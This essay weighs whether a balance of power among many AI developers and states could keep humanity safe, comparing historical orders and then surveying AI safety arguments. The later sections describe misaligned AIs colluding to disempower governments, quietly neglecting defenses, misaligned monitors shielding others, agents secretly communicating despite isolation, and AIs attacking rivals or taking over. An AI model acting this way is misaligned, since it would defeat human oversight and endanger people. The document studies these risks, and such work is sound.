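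The Concert was also less equal than it looks. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that peace after 1815 rested largely on British dominance at sea and Russian dominance on land, rather than on an even balance of power. Smaller countries had little say. Austria crushed a revolution in Naples in 1821 with the approval of Russia and Prussia, and Poland remained divided among all three.

The five governments in the Concert of Europe could watch one another's armies, which took weeks to gather and move, and diplomats could use that time. AI developers can train a dangerous model without any movement that other governments would notice. Europe also survived the Concert's failure, so its leaders could try again, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

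### The early United States

The American states after 1787 went further than Europe's monarchs and designed institutions to restrain one another. *The Philadelphian system*, an article by the political scientist Daniel Deudney first published in 1995, examines these states and challenges the assumption that people must choose between anarchy, where nobody can stop a hostile neighbor, and a hierarchy whose ruler can become a despot. Deudney describes a third option, "negarchy," in which the members check one another and any common government.

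Under this system the United States was something between a full state and a group of independent countries. The federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force, because the states had their own militias and appointed their officers. As late as 1860, the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers for a country of 31 million people. But the states had given up much of their freedom to make foreign policy, and they shared a Congress and courts.

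This is an encouraging precedent for a distributed exit, because the founders were guarding against both a hostile neighbor and a tyrant at the center. But it depended on favorable conditions. The states had just fought a war on the same side, shared a language and many political ideas, and had an ocean between them and Europe's armies.

Expansion kept upsetting the balance between states that allowed slavery and states that didn't. In 1820, Congress agreed to admit Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state to keep the numbers even. California joined as a free state in 1850 without a matching slave state, which gave the free states a majority of 16 to 15. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* dates the system from 1789 to 1861, when its tensions led to a war that ended it. More than 600,000 soldiers died, and the federal government emerged from the war much stronger.

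New AI capabilities could upset the balance among members of an AI agreement, as new territory did among the states, because each one may strengthen some members more than others. Members might have to renegotiate after every major model, whereas Congress had years to negotiate over each new state.

The early United States also shows that members can restrain one another while harming people who have no say. By 1860, the states held nearly four million people in slavery, and much of the bargaining that preserved the union protected slaveholders. A stable balance among AI companies or governments could likewise be bad for everyone else.

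### Nuclear deterrence among nine states

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The main reason is probably that a nuclear power can hide enough weapons, for example on submarines, to strike back after an attack. But deterrence has not prevented smaller wars. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

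The record looks less reassuring in its details. In October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its captain wanted to use the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, an American warning center received signs of a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert.

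Supporters of deterrence can reply that the safeguards worked each time, but those safeguards included the judgment of individual officers, and another officer might have decided differently.

The long peace also doesn't prove that the yearly risk of nuclear war is low. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 77 years would have been 46 percent. At nearly 4 percent a year, it would have been about 5 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5 or 10 percent a year, but it can't distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent.

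Deterrence among the nuclear powers had no enforcer, but the two strongest, the United States and the Soviet Union, did much to keep the number of nuclear states at nine. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The two superpowers then promoted a treaty against the spread of the weapons, with international inspections. The United States also promised to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programs.

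Plans to deter AI projects through the threat of sabotage borrow from this history, but AI lacks several features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile's path reveals who launched it, while the source of a cyberattack or an engineered virus may stay unknown. Bombs need rare materials, whereas a model's weights are easy to copy. A state can also be fairly confident that its hidden submarines will survive an attack next year, but less confident that a future AI won't find them.

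### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Most countries have joined it, but it has no inspectors to check whether they comply.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make civilian medicines. The program employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments got a detailed account only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the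 violation in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the most discouraging precedent for agreements that rely on rivals to punish cheating. The program was enormous, and it continued for well over a decade after a deadly accident that outsiders could see. Other states were suspicious, but that was not enough to make them act together. Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the United States was cheating. Jervis's framework helps explain why neither side could easily reassure the other, since a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

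The Biological Weapons Convention was still worth having. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The weapons' spread was probably also limited because armies found them slow, unpredictable and less useful than the alternatives. Restraint is easier when the forbidden thing isn't very valuable, and few governments or companies would describe advanced AI that way.

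To fill the gap, members began negotiating a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including on verification. CBW Events reports that by the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text of the group's report. Disagreement over the rest could still block the report, because the group works by consensus and provisional agreement on one part binds nobody unless the whole text is agreed. The group's last session is due to run from December 7 to 11, 2026. More than 50 years after the treaty opened for signature, even a successful report would mainly create new bodies and set terms for further talks on verification.

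### Scientists who chose not to build something

Mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because researchers warned about it before anyone could build it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could resist many of the immune defenses of people and other living things, and might be feasible within 10 to 30 years. If they are right, the technology would be offense-dominant, because an infected animal or plant couldn't acquire a new immune system in time.

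Some of the scientists had spent years working toward mirror life themselves. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, signatories acknowledge that curiosity-driven research has led to many useful discoveries, but argue for an exception for mirror life. Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* reports that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped.

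The restraint now has broad support but few formal rules. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine that the lack of an immediate moratorium was disappointing.

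Scientists also disagree about where research on mirror life should stop. Mirror-image proteins and other molecules might be useful in medicine, and making them is far from making a living cell. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes such molecules, as saying that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that mirror genomes and other enabling technologies could be key steps toward a whole organism. A rule that banned only the final step might leave very little time to react once someone had completed the others.

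So far scientists have given up little by not building mirror microbes, and nobody has been able to build them anyway. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that building them would cost about $500 million. That limits the work to well-funded projects that other scientists would probably hear about. But if the cost halved every three years, it would be about $16 million after 15 years. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board raised this concern in March 2026, concluding that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more actors might try.

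The mirror life case shows that experts will sometimes give up a project that could make them famous, even when no one forces them to. Their choice was easier than the one AI developers face, because no large industry depends on mirror bacteria and a country that released them would endanger its own people and crops. AI developers would have to give up large profits, and their governments a possible military advantage.

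### Ostrom's conditions

Small communities have kept shared rules for far longer than rival states have. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage common pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. She found communities that had sustained a shared resource for centuries without government control or private ownership. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such a resource without one or the other.

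In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 bars villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Each family's limit depends on its own land and hay, and anyone can count cows. Officials can fine violators and keep half of the fine, which gives them a reason to check.

From cases like this, Ostrom drew conditions that lasting arrangements tend to share. Several of them apply to AI:

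- Everyone knows who belongs to the group and what each member may do.
- The people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors answer to the members, or are members themselves.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
- Members have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups that govern themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention lacks effective monitoring and penalties, which fits its poor record. The Concert of Europe handled membership and dispute settlement well, at least at first. For AI, large data centers are the closest thing to a resource that monitors can count, though counting them would miss improvements in algorithms.

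Ostrom's conditions also have limits as a guide to AI security. They come from communities of 50 to 15,000 members, who often knew one another and expected their children to go on living together. National governments could stop one village from conquering the next. Penalties that start small make sense only if the group can survive the first few violations, as a village can survive a summer of overgrazing. They would be useless after an AI attack that killed most of humanity.

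### Few actors, visible cheating and survivable mistakes

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Order | Who had to hold back | Could others see cheating? | Cost of one failure | Time to respond | Dominant powers in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Five great powers | Usually | A major war | Weeks or months | Britain and Russia |
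| Early United States | 13 states, later 34 | Usually | Civil war | Months or years | A weak federal government |
| Nuclear deterrence | Nine states | Launches yes, secret programs not always | Possibly hundreds of millions of deaths | Minutes after a warning | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | Rarely | Possibly a pandemic | Years for a program, days or weeks for an outbreak | None that could enforce it |
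| Mirror life | A few specialist laboratories | Partly, through funding and publications | Possibly irreversible ecological disaster | Perhaps a decade before anyone can build it | Governments and research funders |
| Törbel's pasture | One village | Yes | A poor summer | Months | Local and national government |

The orders that prevented war for decades had few powerful members. Where cheating was hard to detect, as with biological weapons, the largest violator went unpunished. Open-weight models could make AI the worst case in both respects, because they could have many owners whose work nobody can monitor. An agreement covering only the few companies able to train the strongest models would be more like the Concert of Europe.

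How long these orders lasted gives a very rough idea of their reliability. The Concert kept the peace among great powers for 39 years, the early American system lasted 72, and nuclear deterrence has held for 77 so far. Two breakdowns in 188 years is about 1.1 percent a year, and at that rate an order would have about a one in three chance of lasting a century. Three cases from such different settings can't support a forecast, and the actual rate for AI could be much higher or lower. But none of these orders has shown a yearly risk close to the tiny one that existential security requires.

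It is also unclear how many of these orders lacked a dominant power. Britain and Russia supported the Concert, and the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither case had a single securing actor in the strict sense, because no state could compel all the others. They are better evidence for an arrangement in which a few strong states restrain one another and police the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention came closest to leaving enforcement to all its members, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

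## Does a balance among AI-equipped actors protect people from the AIs?

The international orders that kept the peace among states relied on human soldiers, diplomats and officers such as Stanislav Petrov. If AIs take over that work, rival states could keep one another in check and still lose control to those AIs.

Cotra expects every country's military to end up depending on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, and she thinks the training could easily give the systems reasons to undermine human control. If the American and Chinese military AIs were both severely misaligned, they might work together to disempower both governments. They could do this even with different goals, as long as each preferred a share of the world to staying under human control.

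### Failing in the same way

AIs could also fail together without any contact with each other. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's response to Buterin, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies might not give people independent protectors, because the companies would all use similar methods and data. One AI's writing can also get into another's training data and make the second act like the first.

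*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harmless case. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their accounts became training data. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now fall into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.77, averaging three forecasts is equivalent to averaging only 1.2 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three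 forecasts are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and suggests that switching architectures may not be enough to reverse it.

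These studies cover older models and measure mistakes, not goals. Two AIs that make the same mistakes won't necessarily betray the same government. But a loyal monitor can still miss another AI's failures if it has the same blind spots.

### Defenses the AIs leave out

Kokotajlo fears that misaligned AIs could also weaken the balance without attacking anyone, by quietly neglecting important defenses. Tom Davidson hopes that human experts would notice the gaps. If they did, developers could train the AIs to stop holding back, which might also remove the misalignment.

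Kokotajlo compared such an AI to OpenAI. He said outside experts could easily list ten good reforms that the company hasn't adopted to prevent a concentration of power, but this doesn't convince the public that its leaders have bad intentions. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that the effect depends on who objects. A few nonprofits might achieve little, but the American government and most of civil society together could change OpenAI's behavior. A company whose whole staff wanted better defenses would have similar influence over its AIs. Kokotajlo accepted this, explaining that he had imagined a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few employees were worried.

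Davidson's check therefore works best if a company routinely brings in outside experts, before anyone has evidence against the AI. Even then, the experts can only notice that an AI has ignored a defense if humans have already thought of it, as they have with air filters.

### Could people make a deal with one of the AIs?

A conspiracy among AIs would be fragile if any member could gain by exposing it. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity and divide what they took. But another participant suggested that one of three such AIs might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources.

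Davidson thinks people have some advantages in making such offers. They have legal institutions that they want to preserve, while AIs that plan to lie and break the law give one another little reason to trust their promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. People may also not have to offer much. Suppose three AIs would each get a third of the world if their takeover succeeded and nothing if it failed, and people offer one of them a guaranteed 5 percent. An AI that values each additional percent equally should accept only if the takeover's chance of success is below 15 percent. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it owns, it should accept if that chance is below 39 percent.

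Finnveden favors offering AIs deals but doubts the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs could arrange for each to hold some power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. A few individuals can't give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's help. And even if a large offer would save humanity, he thinks people probably wouldn't offer that much.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, objected that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they stopped being useful. Asking it for tools to check its honesty wouldn't help, because it could design the tools to exploit errors in human reasoning or in the software that checks proofs. Davidson hoped for evidence that people could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a company's computers. Such evidence might expose a plot,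 but it wouldn't show that the informer will keep its side of the bargain ten years later. Deals therefore look most useful while AIs are still weak enough for people to punish.

### How many AIs would survive?

Bargaining with rival AIs requires that there be more than one. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when several power-seeking AGIs would survive and when the first would eliminate the rest. Their basic model uses the leader's head start, the time an attack takes to prepare and the time a defense takes. The leader ends up alone if

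attack time < head start + defense time

Suppose the leading AI is 60 days ahead of the second, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3. The attack comes on day 6, but the second AI's defense would not be ready until day 63. If the head start is 15 days and an attack takes 30, with a defense still taking 3, the second AI finishes its defense on day 18 and both survive. In this model, a defense that takes longer than an attack always comes too late, however small the head start.

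The AIs in the basic model always attack. In later versions they weigh the risks, and several things make them more cautious. A failed attack might bring retaliation or cost them trade. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to worry that a rival will strike first. More rivals also make complete victory harder. An attacker with an independent 70 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals would have only a 17 percent chance of defeating them all.

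Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many AGIs than with one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. A single winner would then probably be misaligned, but among many survivors, about a tenth would be aligned. That minority might be enough to protect people, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

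The thought experiment assumes that each AGI has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned. With 20 AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned would be 88 percent. But if all 20 developers use the same training method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still 10 percent. Demski's objection therefore undermines much of the advantage of having many AGIs.

An aligned minority of AIs also has to be strong enough to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that safety work might leave aligned systems slightly less capable, and that people could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars among AIs. They assume that AIs would often fight rather than bargain, partly because a leading AI that accepted concessions could still attack later. If so, AIs would also find it harder to collude against people, but people would have to survive the fighting.

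### Overseeing many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to govern large numbers of interacting AIs. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents. For example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them, while a coordinator combines the results into a financial report that none could have written alone. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

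The proposal has four layers. First, agents would trade in a controlled market with limited access to the outside world, each with an identity tied to a legal owner. Second, every agent would have to pass safety tests before entering. Third, monitors would look for collusion and for sudden jumps in a group's abilities, using secret thresholds because agents would learn to stay just below published ones. Fourth, laws and insurers outside the market would hold owners responsible and stop any group of agents from gaining too much power.

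Some agents would also post a bond that they lose if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously. Suppose an agent can gain $1 million by cheating if nobody catches it, and the overseer catches one in five attempts. A bond of just over $4 million makes cheating unprofitable. If the overseer starts to protect cheating agents and catches only one in fifty attempts, the bond would have to exceed $49 million.

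*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs monitored by other AIs from the same population. Aligned AIs leave part of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything unless a monitor catches them. Suppose aligned AIs give up 20 percent, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and confiscate half their resources. If every monitor reports the AIs it catches, misaligned AIs lose 25 percent on average, so they die out. But misaligned monitors don't report anyone, so once more than a fifth of the population is misaligned, their average loss falls below 20 percent and they take over.

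Tomašev and colleagues recognize similar weaknesses. Their layers protect strongly only if they fail largely independently of one another. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the agents, and safer agents may lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. The plan also needs some central enforcement, which powerful people or the agents could capture. Each country could run its own market to keep the plan distributed, but an agent banned in one might then move to another with weaker rules.

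### Losing influence without a takeover

Even AIs that never collude or disobey could leave people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues, who call this gradual disempowerment, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, voting and consumer choice lose much of their force.

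Competition is enough to drive this process. Suppose two companies are identical except that only one has people review every important decision. If the company with human review grows by 5 percent a year and its rival by 10 percent, its share of their combined business falls from a half to a fifth in 30 years, even though the company never shrinks. States face the same pressure when a rival makes its army or administration faster by removing people. A balance of power can make this worse, because it keeps the rivals competing. Ammann, one of the paper's coauthors, calls this danger competitive erosion.

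At first, people might become richer while controlling a smaller part of the economy. Later, AI-run industries could outbid them for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. This could happen even if each AI always did exactly what its owner asked.

Checks between institutions may not stop gradual disempowerment. If automation takes away people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But the government would then no longer depend on its citizens, even though they relied on it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people. They also believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

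Norway is a partial counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government could do without that work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, those workers would keep much of their leverage.

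Competition among AIs could help people as long as people produce something the AIs want. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a misaligned superintelligence that must compete with rivals for human output, and argues that a vast difference in strength doesn't guarantee catastrophe. Competition among people has the opposite effect. In the mutualism model, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets no more than it would without a deal.

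### What diversity would have to mean

AIs from different companies provide useful diversity only if they would fail for different reasons. That requires different training methods and data, and probably different ways of checking alignment. If ten companies adapted the same open-weight model, their AIs would all have the same hidden flaws.

AIs can also have different jobs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argues that people could safely use superintelligent systems they don't trust. Some would propose plans, others would compete to find faults in them, and people would choose among the plans. Collusion gets harder when many systems have opposed tasks, when they can't communicate freely, and when a single honest critic can expose the rest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that regularly bringing in new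 agents can break up established cartels.

These conditions are harder to maintain than to design. In August, METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had found a way to communicate and acted together. Drexler's design is also better suited to a laboratory that controls which systems can communicate than to rival armies, whose AIs interact on the open internet.

Diversity also has a drawback. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the more AIs differ, the harder it is to align them all with the same method. For example, five developers might have to choose between sharing one method with a 90 percent chance of working for everyone and using five independent methods that each have a 50 percent chance of working.

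| | One shared method | Five different methods |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI is aligned | 90% | 97% |
| All five are aligned | 90% | 3% |

Using different methods is slightly safer than sharing one if a single aligned AI can expose and stop the others, but far less safe if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe by itself. Diversity is therefore most valuable where defenders already have the advantage over attackers.

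None of this would prevent gradual disempowerment, because AIs with different flaws can all still be cheaper to employ than people. To keep their influence, people would need power that doesn't depend on being the best workers, such as ownership of AI companies, votes that decide who commands the army, and physical control over the data centers.

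## What would have to be true, and done, for a distributed exit to work?

A distributed exit needs more than AIs that fail separately. The table lists six conditions, each with a sign people could look for and a rough assessment of its status in late 2026.

| Condition | Observable sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders deploy each defense before the matching attack spreads | Most exposed organizations have the defense by the time open-weight models have the ability | Not met in software, where Moody's finds that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws under attack |
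| No cheap, hidden, offense-dominant weapon is within reach | Independent teams with the best AI and a small budget keep failing to plan a catastrophic attack | Unknown |
| No lead is long enough to be decisive | The leader's best internal model is only slightly more capable than its rivals' | Met for released models, since Epoch AI's scores in May put four companies within about four months of one another |
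| Few actors have the most dangerous AI | Few organizations can train or run models above an agreed danger level | Partly met, though Raschka found the best open model only 64 days behind at its release |
| Others can see cheating in time | Inspectors find deliberately planted violations before a real cheater could have won | Barely tested |
| AIs are aligned, or at least fail independently | One company's AI reliably catches planted misbehavior in another's | Doubtful, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their errors |

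Some of these signs could mislead. Teams that fail to plan an attack this year may succeed with next year's AI. A trusted defense can suddenly be called into question, as encryption was. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models companies keep internal, so inspectors would have to test those too.

### Necessary conditions and substitutes

A distributed exit would fail if there were even one weapon that many actors could afford, that they could prepare without anyone noticing, and that no defense could stop. If a weapon lacks even one of these properties, people have some way to limit the threat. Nuclear weapons, for example, are expensive, and filters slow the spread of airborne diseases.

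For any one danger, the expected number of catastrophes per year is roughly

n × a × (1 − v) × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of actors with the means to attack, a is the yearly chance that each one tries, v is the chance that others notice and stop an attempt beforehand, and d is the chance that defenses stop the attack itself. If 1,000 actors each have a 0.1 percent chance of attacking, others catch half the attempts, and defenses stop 90 percent of the rest, the risk is about 5 percent a year. With only ten actors and no defenses, it would be 0.5 percent, assuming others still catch half the attempts.

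A small number of actors, the ability to detect cheating, and working defenses can therefore substitute for one another, but only when they address the same danger. Strong defenses can also partly make up for a rival's lead.

A distributed exit needs AIs that are aligned or that fail independently, at least where people rely on AI for protection. If AIs did both the watching and the defending, and all of them failed together, the yearly risk in the example with 1,000 actors would rise from 5 to 63 percent.

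### Where the conditions conflict

The main conflict, which Cotra points out, is between keeping races close and leaving time for alignment. Suppose three companies are each a month apart, and making an AI trustworthy takes six months. If only the leader does this work, it drops to last place, four months behind the company that was third.

If all three companies do the work at the same time, the gaps between them stay the same and all their AIs become safer. A joint slowdown therefore removes the conflict, but each company must be able to verify that the others have slowed down. People can tolerate a closer race when inspectors are better at catching cheaters.

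Spreading AI creates another conflict, because an open-weight release weakens the leader's advantage but gives more actors dangerous AI. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, a strategy paper from RAND, an American research organization, lists proliferation as one reason why no single actor might be able to dictate terms to the world. Proliferation could prevent domination but still leave many potential attackers.

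RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep several strategies open, because nobody knows how close the danger is or whether rivals can cooperate. The strategy closest to a distributed exit, which RAND calls "Preparedness," combines voluntary commitments, independent testing and incident reporting with a society able to recover from AI incidents.

### Liability

In *d/acc*, also published as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Buterin argues that holding users legally liable when AI causes harm creates the best incentives, because users decide what an AI does. The risk of a lawsuit would push them toward tools that follow instructions and away from agents that pursue goals on their own.

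Holding users liable has limits, because many are too poor to pay for a disaster and some are anonymous. Buterin answers that AI companies also have customers with plenty to lose, and would have to make products those customers were willing to risk using. He would also accept liability for developers and for businesses that provide AI services, since they are easier to find and usually richer than users.

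He also thinks the law can reasonably place extra duties on developers who keep control of what they build. Companies that publish their models' weights would then have fewer duties, which could encourage releases that nobody can recall.

Buterin's proposal to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable would directly reward defense. Suppose a water company has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI hijacks its computers and causes $500 million of harm. Full liability gives it a reason to spend up to $50,000 a year on prevention. But if the company is worth only $20 million, it can't lose more than that, so it has reason to spend only up to $2,000 a year. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, because an insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge careless companies more.

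Liability requires only national courts, so it doesn't reintroduce a single securing actor. But it barely applies to armies, and no court would be left to hear a case after human extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that safety requires regulation as well as liability, and agrees that liability alone is not enough.

### Two rules for the leading companies

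Cotra proposes two rules to keep the leading company from gaining too much power. The company would have to sell outsiders access to any model it uses internally. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently.

The first rule would stop a company from keeping a vastly superior AI to itself. The company would still have an advantage over outsiders, because it could charge them a high price or reserve most of its chips for its own work. Attackers could also buy access on the day the company started using the model, leaving defenders no time to prepare. Safeguards against misuse would help, but they would make the public version less useful than the internal one.

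A waiting period could ease this problem. Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Defenders could have the model during that time, and everyone else could buy access at the end of it. The company then wouldn't be using the model to pull further ahead while defenders prepared.

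Training AIs to obey the law would make it harder for a company to seize power. It would protect less against governments, because they write the laws, and an AI that obeyed a dictatorship's laws would serve the dictator.

Both rules would require a third party to check compliance, as Cotra acknowledges. A national regulator or independent inspectors could do this without any power over other countries. But if nearly all the strongest AI companies were in one country, its regulator could decide which AI the whole world received. The rules therefore fit a distributed exit best when several countries have strong AI companies.

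### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders access to powerful models, and OpenAI has similar programs. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026), OpenAI offered a biology model to vetted developers and American government partners. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), it committed $1 billion to subsidized security tools, training and technical support for organizations that run essential services.

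A billion dollars is not much money for protecting so many organizations. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. If they split all of it evenly, each would get $20,000, which wouldn't pay an engineer for a year.

Help with installing defenses may be worth more than a longer head start. Suppose defenders get a model two months before attackers, then need two weeks to find a flaw, a month to write the patch and three months to install it everywhere. They would be exposed for two and a half months. Another month of early access would cut that by a month, while halving installation time would cut it by six weeks.

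Early access also lets the company decide who counts as a defender. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI will start with American operators and expand to other countries later. A hospital in Kenya could face the same attackers while it waits. EconoTimes reports Buterin's broader worry that countries could come to depend on a few leading companies.

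None of this requires an enforcer as long as companies cooperate. But if one company immediately sells or publishes an equally capable model, defenders lose their head start. Governments could encourage companies to give defenders early and discounted access, an option Bengio and colleagues mention. To guarantee a head start worldwide, governments would need a way to delay releases in every country with a leading developer.

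### Who pays for resilience?

Resilience is a society's ability to resist a shock, keep working through it, recover and adapt. AI developers bear only part of the harm their models might cause, so they have too little reason to pay for resilience. The table combines 2025 commitments listed by Bengio and colleagues with newer ones from OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation. The figure for the foundation's 2026 budget comes from The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

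| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical work on AI resilience |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Up to £4 million | Projects that safeguard systems society relies on |
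| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1 billion | All its programs for the year |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Cyber defense of essential services |

These figures shouldn't be added, since the foundation's yearly spending presumably counts toward its larger pledge. Much of the money also has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. According to OpenAI, the foundation's resilience program covers AI's effects on children as well as biosecurity and safer AI models.

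Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, or an average of $125 billion a year. The foundation's planned spending for 2026 is less than 1 percent of that yearly average. But some useful defenses are cheap by comparison. The foundation's $25 billion pledge could pay for the $1.5 billion of respirators for essential workers and the $20 billion of home air filters, if it went to nothing else.

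Funders also have little evidence about which measures work against AI risks, as Bengio and colleagues note. They might fix one system and overlook another that it depends on. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept employees from getting to work.

Governments could promise in advance to buy tens of millions of respirators that meet a set standard, so that manufacturers would build factories before an outbreak. Any country can do this alone, and the only enforcement it needs is the collection of its own taxes. Public money would also make defenses less dependent on OpenAI's foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI and might have to cut its budget if the company did badly.

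### A temporary cut in computing power

Buterin's other stopgap is to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He would turn to it only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability (quoted in Bitcoinist). He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports a pause, also wants to target chips (*The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026).

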